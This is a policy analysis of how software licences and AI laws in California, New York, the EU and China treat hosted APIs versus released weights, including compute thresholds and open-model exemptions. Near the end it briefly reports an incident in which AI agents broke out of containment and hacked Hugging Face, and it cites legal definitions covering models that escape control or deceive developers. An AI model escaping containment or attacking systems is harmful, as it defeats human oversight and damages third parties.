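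Elastic had moved its programs Elasticsearch and Kibana from a permissive licence to a choice between the SSPL and its own Elastic License 2.0. The Elastic License forbids offering the software as a managed service, according to DevClass' *Elasticsearch will be open source again as CTO declares changed landscape*. In August 2024 Elastic announced that it would add the AGPL as a third choice within weeks. Its founder, Shay Banon, wrote in the announcement that the earlier change had been painful but "it worked", because Amazon was now fully invested in a fork, a separately developed version of the program.

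Redis, another database company, went through the same sequence faster. It adopted the SSPL in March 2024 and added the AGPL as an option in May 2025. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, Trollope (2025) wrote that the SSPL had achieved the company's goal, since AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had damaged its relationship with the Redis community. Amanda Brock, head of the advocacy group OpenUK, wondered in The Stack how long the return to open source would last. Redis's original author, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez, 2025), concluded from readers' responses that the AGPL's main advantage over the SSPL was that people understood it.

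Both companies considered the cloud providers' departure a success. Neither reported that any provider had published the software behind its service, as the SSPL nominally requires. Elasticsearch's earlier versions were available under a permissive licence, so a rival could build on them without accepting the new terms. The SSPL's very broad disclosure duty gave hosts a reason to replace the software, which they were able to do.

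### What the record shows about compliance

No court appears to have published a ruling on what section 13 of the AGPL requires. The best-known AGPL case in the United States concerns section 7, which lets recipients remove "further restrictions" added to the licence. The database company Neo4j had released a program under the AGPL with an added restriction on commercial use, and John Mark Suhy and others relied on section 7 to publish a version without it. Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, reported that a district court temporarily barred Suhy and others from calling the result "free and open source". Open Source Initiative's *User beware* and heise online's *Possible precedent* describe the concern this caused, and the Free Software Foundation submitted a statement supporting Suhy's side on appeal. The case does not settle who counts as a network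 user or how much of a service's code an operator must share.

A ruling on the ordinary GPL suggests what a breach might cost. In *Artifex v. Hancom*, a company had used the program Ghostscript without following the GPL or buying the commercial licence. According to Black Duck, the court held in 2017 that the unpaid licence fee was an appropriate measure of damages. If courts treated the AGPL the same way, a company that sells commercial licences could claim its usual fee, but a volunteer project that sells none would find its loss harder to quantify.

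The evidence on how firms respond to the AGPL is stronger for some responses than for others. Google's and Yahoo's written policies show that some firms avoid the code altogether, and the forks show that cloud companies will pay for years of separate development to escape stricter terms. Evidence that firms buy exceptions is mostly indirect, from sellers' business models and buyers' internal guidance. The evidence is weakest for compliance, because a visitor to a website usually can't tell whether the operator has modified an AGPL program. An operator who ignores section 13 may therefore never attract a complaint.

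Adoption counts record how many authors chose a licence, but not how many servers run the programs, how many operators changed them, or how many offered the changes to users. The counts also depend on where researchers look. RedMonk found GPL version 2 to be 34 times more common on GitHub than in collections of packaged software, which are closer to what companies deploy. Elastic pointed to the popularity of Grafana, a program under the AGPL, as proof that the licence does not reduce usage, but nobody knows how many more people would have used Grafana under a permissive licence.

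### Hosting as distribution in AI licences

In 2014 Fontana was trying to draft a new network copyleft licence and thought that widening the definition of "distribution" was an unworkable way to do it. Writers of AI licences later did this. They wanted anyone who provided a model to pass on the restrictions on its use, and a host that never handed over a copy would otherwise have escaped that duty.

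BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote the Open RAIL-M licence for general use with AI models. In it, BigScience (2022) defines distribution as any sharing of a model with a third party, including "API-based or web access" to a hosted service. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, has nearly the same definition for Google's Gemma family of downloadable models.

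Under Google's terms, a company that downloads an older Gemma model and sells access to it unchanged through an API must include Google's use restrictions in its customer contract as an enforceable provision, tell customers that the restrictions apply, and give recipients a copy of the terms. A company that distributes the weights must also include a short text file identifying the licence, but Google exempts hosted services from this. Open RAIL-M has much the same requirements, and a host must also require its users to comply. Open RAIL-M's 13 restricted uses include harassing people, giving medical advice, and spreading machine-generated content without disclosing that a machine produced it.

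Both licences apply to a host whether or not it has modified the model, whereas section 13 of the AGPL applies only to a host that has modified the program. Like copyleft licences, they require their terms to be passed downstream, but they don't require improvements to be shared, so a host that fine-tunes a Gemma model can keep the new weights to itself.

| Question | AGPL version 3, section 13 | Open RAIL-M | Gemma terms |
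|---|---|---|---|
| Does hosting an unmodified copy create a duty? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What must the host give its users? | An offer of the modified program's source code | The licence and its restrictions on use | The terms and their restrictions on use |
| Must the host share its own changes? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the host disclose tests or known risks? | No | No | No |

The AI licences also try to keep some control over released copies. BigScience asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model, and both licences reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". Google can terminate a user's rights for a breach, after which the user must delete every copy. These clauses create legal duties but give a developer no technical means of reaching a copy on someone else's computer.

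Such terms still cover many models but are far from universal. Google's newest family, Gemma 4, has a separate licence. In May 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reported that almost 650,000 of the 1.7 million models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had a licence. Of those, 12.1% had licences that restricted use, and 61.5% had ordinary open source licences. The restricted group included Gemma, Meta's Llama, and DeepSeek's V2 and V3, while Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi had prominent releases without such restrictions. A licence can restrict use without defining hosting as distribution, so the share of licensed models with that wider definition is probably below 12.1%.

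### Whether the terms travel, and whether anyone can enforce them

Many licence restrictions seem to disappear once programmers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular Hugging Face models into about 136,000 GitHub repositories, where programmers keep a project's code. They judged that the repository's licence conflicted with the model's in 35.5% of the links between a model and a repository. Most of these conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific licence in a project with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a repository that kept a licence of that kind.

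These figures depend heavily on how one defines a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own rules for AI licences; when they applied a compatibility table developed for the EU, the share fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. They also compared only the licences and did not examine what developers did with the models. A GitHub project may contain only a few lines of code that fetch a model from Hugging Face, in which case its author has not necessarily redistributed the model. Open RAIL-M and the Gemma terms require API hosts to include the restrictions in their contracts with customers, but the study did not examine those contracts.

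Even simple duties to pass on licence information often fail at the start of the chain. Permissive licences typically ask people to keep the licence text and a copyright notice with the work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found both with only 3.2% of models that had a permissive label, compared with 74.2% of applications. One popular model lacked its licence text, so the developers of the 907 applications that used it had not received a text to pass on. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that in 91,067 of 232,270 chains of linked datasets, models and applications, an item with an unknown licence led to one with a definite label. It advises rights holders who care about compliance to use contracts or controlled access as well as labels.

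The licences are vague about who should act against misuse. Mitchell pointed out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that a host must make the restrictions enforceable but may not have to enforce them. If someone used a hosted model to harass a stranger, it is unclear whether the stranger or the original developer could sue. Mitchell suggested that a stronger licence could let victims enforce the terms and oblige hosts to report suspected violations to the developer. McDuff and colleagues, who support restrictions on use, concede that tools for detecting violations are "severely lacking".

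Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that the terms have much legal force in the United States. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. Copyright protects expression, not procedures, and a model's weights can be viewed as a purely functional procedure for turning inputs into outputs. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people who copy them don't need the licence's permission.

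A developer could still argue that the user accepted a contract. Google anticipates this argument by stating that anyone who uses Gemma agrees to its terms, wherever they obtained the model. Henderson and Lemley see two obstacles to contract claims. Some US courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy, and a contract binds only people who have dealt with the company. As of late 2024, no developer had tested such a claim by seeking damages or a court order, although people had openly used image generators to make the non-consensual sexual images that their licences forbade. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that made such images, but under public law.

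### How far the analogy reaches

The history of these licences is most useful to lawmakers deciding what should trigger a disclosure duty. Open RAIL-M and the Gemma terms each use a single definition to cover hosts that the GPL and the AGPL miss, much as the definition of deployment in California's Senate Bill 53 covers both APIs and released weights. The scope of the duty also matters, since hosts tolerated the AGPL's requirement to share changes to one program much better than the SSPL's requirement to publish everything around it.

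The analogy is weaker on who owes the duty. A licence binds people who need the owner's permission, so it doesn't bind the owner. MongoDB can sell its own database as a service without publishing the software behind it, and Google can host Gemma without following the conditions it sets for others. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers may have no licensees. Licences therefore place duties on third-party hosts and modifiers, whereas safety laws mainly concern the developer. A statute can bind all of these parties without relying on copyright.

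Companies avoided the AGPL by choosing another program, buying an exception or maintaining a fork. None of these would exempt a developer from a statute that covers every powerful model, although the developer might withhold the model from that jurisdiction or use it only internally.

The bans on AGPL code also do not show that companies would go to the same lengths to avoid a transparency duty. Google says it fears having to publish the source code of Search or Gmail. A summary of a model's test results does not let a competitor run the model. A duty to let outsiders inspect weights would be closer to what Google fears, but a law could require those outsiders to keep what they see confidential. Copyleft cannot require confidentiality, because its purpose is to let every recipient share and reuse the code.

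Source code also exists before anyone asks for it, so an operator only has to make it available, but information about risk may not exist until someone has tested the model. A third-party host that can pass on the text of a licence still can't pass on safety tests that the developer never ran or never published. A law that treated hosting as distribution would still have to decide which party must do the testing.

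California has already combined the two approaches. Henderson and Lemley describe the state's AI Transparency Act of 2024, which requires developers to build hidden markers into AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin. A developer that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep this feature working. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system. The duty passes to licensees by contract, as it does under Open RAIL-M, but the requirement to stop no longer depends on whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights.

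## The case for the same duties on every route to users

Open RAIL-M and the Gemma terms both count hosting as a way of distributing a model. California, New York and the European Union do much the same by statute, mainly because of the harm a model can cause rather than copyright. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer just as much whether the criminal downloaded the weights or paid for API access. The harm depends largely on what the model can do for the people who can use it, and the developer usually knows more about this before release than anyone else.

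A disclosure rule that applied only to released weights would miss the models most people use. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on servers their developers own or rent, and outsiders cannot download the main models behind them. A developer could avoid such a rule by keeping its weights private, much as companies kept their changes to GPL programs secret by offering the programs as services. A developer could avoid a rule limited to services by publishing the weights and leaving the hosting to others.

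Disclosure arguably matters more for hosted models, since outsiders cannot inspect them directly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's Senate Bill 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws while AI is changing too fast for anyone to be sure which rules would work. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than detailed rules. A law that left out hosted models would collect little evidence about the most widely used systems.

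Supporters of equal duties can accept that the two routes differ in danger and that a developer loses control of a downloaded copy. The public still has reason to ask a developer what its model can do and what safeguards limit its misuse, whether the developer serves the model over an API or releases the weights. Requiring the same tests and the same form for both routes is harder to defend.

### California's definition of "deploy"

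Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...". This wording covers API access, downloads, and fine-tuning of a hosted model by a customer who never holds a copy. One outside customer is enough, so a developer that supplied a model privately to a single bank would have to publish a report about it.

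The basic report is short, covering the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. All of this applies equally well to an API and a download. Large developers, defined as those that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, must provide the fuller report with risk assessments. They must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2025) notes that they must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification".

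The statute's definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on how a model reaches users. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

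The law lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if they can find it outside a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. The developer of a hosted model therefore cannot disregard a dangerous answer on the ground that someone else's released weights would give the same one.

The state attorney general enforces the law, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Only large developers face this penalty. According to ZwillGen (2025), the state's emergency office and attorney general will publish yearly summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports they receive, starting in January 2027.

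### New York, the European Union and China

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The original covered models that exceeded both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model instead. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended act closely tracks California's Senate Bill 53.

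New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a developer elsewhere that serves New Yorkers through an API should expect to comply. Developers get 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a state regulator can write further rules, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* points out. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law. All three states face some uncertainty because President Trump's December 2025 executive order raised the prospect of federal lawsuits against state AI laws.

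The EU's AI Act uses the language of product law. A developer owes duties once it places a general-purpose model "on the market", which Article 3 defines as first making the model available in the EU. This means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. An introductory passage of the Act lists APIs, direct downloads, software libraries and physical copies as ways of doing so. The definition may slightly favour released weights, because the requirement of commercial activity could exclude a university group that publishes weights purely for research, and such groups rarely sell API access.

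The EU requires more of developers than California does, but less of what they report reaches the public. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act requires the developer to publish only a summary of the training content. Most technical documentation goes to the Commission on request or to companies that build on the model. Developers that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

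These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. From 2 August 2026, the Act empowers the Commission to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China. Article 22 expressly includes services provided through an API. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering the public such a service. The measures would therefore not cover a Chinese laboratory that only published weights, but they would cover a company that hosted those weights for the Chinese public.

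A service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. An application that only calls an already filed model through an API can usually complete a lighter registration. This arrangement suits a government concerned mainly with what services show the public, because every service has an operator who can be told to change its output. It does little about a person who downloads a model and uses it privately to plan an attack. The GPL has the opposite gap, since it requires people to share source code when they distribute software but not when they only run it as a service.

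| Law | Trigger | API open to customers | Weights for download | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Making the model available to a third party | Yes | Yes | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Closely follows California | Yes | Yes | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | First commercial supply in the EU | Yes | Yes, if the supply is commercial | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
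| China, Interim Measures | Service to the public in mainland China | Yes, if the public can use it | No | Any size |

### Two models under California and EU law

Suppose a firm that earned $600 million last year trains a model with 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations. It lets a few outside specialists test the model, which California does not count as deployment. It then sells API access, and six months later publishes the same weights for anyone to download.

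In California, the firm must have its framework in place and publish a transparency report by the day the API opens. It must publish the fuller report because its revenue exceeded $500 million last year. If it had earned only $400 million last year, it would have to publish just the basic report for now, even if it earned $600 million this year.

Releasing the weights later is also a deployment, since it lets people copy the model. But according to National Law Review, the duty to report arises when a developer deploys a "new or substantially modified" frontier model. The firm has not changed the weights, and after six months of sales the model is hardly new. Removing the filters that ran on the firm's servers probably does not count as modifying the model, because the statute defines a model by its training. The firm could reasonably argue that its old report is enough, even if that report's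 risk assessment relied on filters that downloaders will not have.

Other parts of the law narrow this gap. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, and the developer must follow it. Releasing the weights would require that review, although the public might never see the outcome. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer would be unwise to leave up a report that says filters protect every user of the model. Neither provision clearly requires a second report.

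In the EU, the firm's revenue does not affect whether the duties apply. Training took 20 times the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the firm has to notify the Commission, possibly before training ends. All the systemic-risk duties apply once it offers the API to European customers. They continue if the firm publishes the weights, because they bind the developer for as long as the model is available, and the exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. Publishing the weights does not count as a second "placing on the market", which can happen only once per model. The firm would have to revise any assessment that had assumed API-only access, since that assessment would no longer describe the risk.

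Now suppose the firm had used 8×10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model would be below California's threshold, so the firm would owe no transparency report for the API or the weights, even if it had also trained larger models, because the report concerns a particular frontier model. In the EU, the firm would owe the same duties as before, because its model would still be at eight times the threshold.

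| | 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations | 8×10<sup>25</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| California, when the API opens | Full report, with risk assessments | No report |
| California, when the same weights come out | A deployment, but probably no new report | No report |
| EU, when the API opens | All systemic-risk duties | All systemic-risk duties |
| EU, when the same weights come out | The duties continue | The duties continue |

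The smaller model could pass California's threshold later. The statute counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) that the developer adds. Another 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations would bring the total to 1.1×10<sup>26</sup>, and the firm would have to produce a report when it deployed the new version. The EU also counts computation used to generate artificial training data, so the same model can have a larger total under EU rules than under California's.

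### The compute threshold

The smaller model is not unusual. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Anthropic therefore did not reach the figure by leaving out training that California would count.

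A reply in the same discussion, however, suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the threshold. If any Claude model does, Anthropic is a frontier developer under Senate Bill 53 and needs a framework. But it does not have to publish a transparency report for Claude models below the threshold, however capable or widely used they are. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a less willing developer with equally efficient methods could publish nothing.

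A definition of deployment that covers every route is thus neutral only among models above the threshold. Below it, a developer can open an API to the whole world or put the weights on a public website without owing a report for either. This affects released weights at least as much as hosted models. Meta reported using about 3.8×10<sup>25</sup> operations to pre-train the largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights it published in 2024. For other models a common approximation gives the total:

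training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active for each token × training tokens

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters, or weights, for each token (a word or piece of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Two of the best-known releases of weights would therefore have needed no report in California, even though the statute's wording plainly covers downloads.

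Outsiders can also use the formula to check compute more easily when weights are released. Anyone with the files can count the parameters, and developers of such models often say how many tokens they used. For a hosted model, the public usually has neither number. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude, and acknowledged that revealing the truth was a competitive disadvantage. If a hosted model has no transparency report, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer broke the law or was exempt.

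According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that other people can verify. Developers can apply a definition based on compute before training because they plan training runs in advance, but Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence that compute is hard for other people to verify.

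Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, matching the EU. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would cover the 8×10<sup>25</sup> model and the largest Llama 3.1 model, but not DeepSeek V3. This wider coverage would be temporary. If the computation needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need about 1.1×10<sup>25</sup> in two years and would fall below the new threshold during the third.

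Lawmakers could measure abilities more directly. Kaplan considers using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it as a basis for common limits on frontier models. But it leaves out whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning, a stage that California's compute count includes. The EU allows the Commission to designate a model below the 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold as posing systemic risk after considering factors such as its test results and reach. The Act presumes a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, but people who download weights often don't register with anyone, so hosted models will tend to meet this test first.

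Lowering the compute threshold would not close every gap that people have blamed on it. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the law did not cover the incident because it relies on compute. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Separately, the law's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside that definition even if the model was far above the compute threshold.

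### Secrets, small firms and a single report

Developers object that publishing safety information can expose trade secrets or help attackers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lets them redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Public-records requests also don't cover the incident reports and internal-risk summaries that developers send to the state.

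This answers the objection, but it leaves readers with less information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much can be redacted. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and agreed that the company could redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could trust the conclusions somewhat more because an outsider had seen what was removed. Senate Bill 53 does not guarantee that an outsider will see the unredacted version of a transparency report, so the public may have to rely largely on the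 developer's word when a risk assessment is redacted.

Developers have less reason to withhold safety information once a model's weights are public, because competitors can study its design directly and attackers can search for its weaknesses without reading a report. The developer may still have secrets in its training methods and data. The law can apply the same redaction standard to released weights and models served over an API, and still let the developer of an API model withhold more.

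Legislators have limited the cost to small developers mainly by setting revenue thresholds. A developer with revenue below $500 million owes only the basic report, which one person could write in an afternoon, and owes nothing unless it has paid for an enormous training run. New York originally used compute to decide which developers were "large", but an amendment replaced compute with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* welcomes the clear, narrow scope that the two thresholds give Senate Bill 53, but doubts that the bill's definition of a frontier model will last.

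A revenue test, however, can make a developer's duties depend on how it releases its model. A company that sells API access earns money whenever people use its model, but one that gives its weights away may earn very little from a model that millions of people run. If both trained models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the seller could have to disclose a summary of its risk assessments, while the publisher would have to disclose only contact details and intended uses. Counting affiliates' revenue solves this for publishers such as Meta and Alibaba, which belong to very rich groups, but not for an independent laboratory funded by investors. A test based on spending, like New York's original $100 million cost threshold, would treat the two companies more equally.

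The current protection for small firms may not last. In November 2026 a report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommended much heavier duties. Under its recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Independent testing costs far more than a short report, so if legislators required it of every developer, they could no longer answer the cost objection by saying that small firms have little to do.

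The strongest objection is that a single form of report suits neither route. Readers of a report on a hosted model need to know about its filters, monitoring and how the developer handles updates. For released weights, they need to know how easily someone can strip out the safety training, and what the model can do afterwards. A developer of released weights may also learn little about how people use them. New York's law makes some allowance for this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the terms on which Governor Hochul signed it, which let a developer describe the limits of its own knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party has modified.

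Developers can have the same duties on every route without writing identical reports. Senate Bill 53 prescribes no form, and a developer can comply with a document written for an API, for a download or for both. Its weakness is timing, because the firm in the example could publish its weights six months after its only report. Legislators could close that gap by requiring a supplement whenever a developer opens a new route. The supplement would cover which earlier safeguards no longer work and what the developer has tested without them. New York's regulator may be able to ask for something similar under its rulemaking power, without a new statute.

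## The case for treating released weights differently

Some people think developers should owe lighter duties when they publish a model's weights, because anyone can then examine the model. Others think developers should owe heavier duties before release, because nobody can take the model back.

Both views had influential supporters in the United States in 2026. In August the White House completed a voluntary plan for testing powerful models before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the plan covered closed American models with leading hacking abilities and exempted American open models. A week earlier, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had called for mandatory safety testing of all models, open and closed. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026),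 politicians were then debating how to respond to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act gives developers of open models a limited exemption. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) removes the first two duties for open models. Article 54 excuses open-model developers based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

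The copyright policy and the public summary are still required because, according to the Act's introductory text, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it dealt with copyright.

| Duty | Ordinary hosted model | Ordinary model under the exemption | Systemic-risk model, open or hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
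| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must publish the weights, with information about the model's architecture (its internal design) and how to use it. It can't charge for the model, but it can sell optional services alongside it.

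The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that limit use to research, forbid redistribution or require very large users to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licence fails on the last ground because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a licence. The permissive MIT licence passes. The guidelines allow some narrow bans on dangerous uses, so a licence like Open RAIL-M, which restricts 13 uses, would need closer review.

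The exemption applies to the model however people access it. If a developer publishes weights under the MIT licence and also sells API access to the same model, it does not owe its API customers the information they would get from the developer of a closed model.

However, the exemption removes very little safety disclosure. The technical documentation for an ordinary model covers its design, training process, data, computation and energy use. Only the documentation for a systemic-risk model has to describe safety evaluations. Below that level, these rules don't require the developer of a hosted model to test it for dangerous abilities, so the exemption excuses the developer of an open model only from paperwork.

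The Act's introductory text says that models with public weights, architecture and usage information ensure "high levels of transparency and openness". This could justify excusing a developer from describing a model that anyone can inspect, but it does not justify excusing the developer of a systemic-risk model from safety tests, because publishing the weights does not disclose test results.

The Act also treats release as hard to reverse. According to its introductory text, the duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model is especially important when an open release is planned, because the required measures may be harder to carry out afterwards. The Act therefore contains both arguments, one for ordinary models and the other for the most capable ones.

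### The argument for lighter duties

Advocates of open models have broader reasons for wanting lighter duties. Released weights let outsiders check a developer's safety claims, whereas readers of a safety report have to trust the developer. Tse and colleagues favour strict testing of the most capable open models, but they accept that release allows people the developer did not choose to examine them, including regulators, civil society groups and engineers at other companies. A university group that earned nothing from its weights but faced the same compliance costs as a company selling API access might also stop publishing them.

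The people who would lose most have few alternatives. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models could also reduce safety. Most countries cannot train or host leading models. Only 39 have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer specialized AI chips. If people elsewhere cannot download a suitable model, they will turn to informal channels, smuggled chips or providers in countries with weaker rules. Regulators see less of this activity than of activity on supervised services, so a restriction may hide misuse without preventing it.

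The evidence for this displacement is indirect. People evade limits on hardware, and Gomes cites a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips when US authorities broke it up in 2025. Staff also ignore bans on public AI tools, many of which are hosted services. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

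Neither example concerns a disclosure duty. Publishing a test report doesn't make a model harder to download. The duty would drive users elsewhere only if it led the developer to withhold the weights or delay their release for a long time.

Gomes does not ask for untested releases either. The paper's proposals include safety evaluations before release, compulsory testing by experts who try to make a model misbehave, and chips that record large training runs. The paper is a better argument against banning open models than against testing them.

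Displacement is a more serious problem when a rule binds developers in only one country. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. If a US law burdened only American publishers, users could switch to Chinese weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should develop safer open models of its own so that it does not leave the field to China. The EU avoids part of the problem by applying its duties to any developer that supplies the European market, wherever it is based.

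### What open developers disclose

The EU's exemption assumes that publishing weights makes a model transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) provides a way to check this. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the five developers of open models had a higher overall average than the eight developers of closed models. They also led in all three of the index's domains, which cover how a company built its model, the model itself, and its use after release.

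Within those domains, their lead disappears on some of the subjects most closely related to safety. The table averages the percentage scores that Wan and colleagues gave each company. The first column includes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which also have a column of their own.

| Subject | All five open developers | DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | Eight closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 80% | 75% | 13% |
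| How the company acquired its data | 52% | 22% | 18% |
| Risks | 40% | 13% | 28% |
| Safeguards in the model | 32% | 7% | 40% |
| Monitoring after release | 40% | 10% | 45% |

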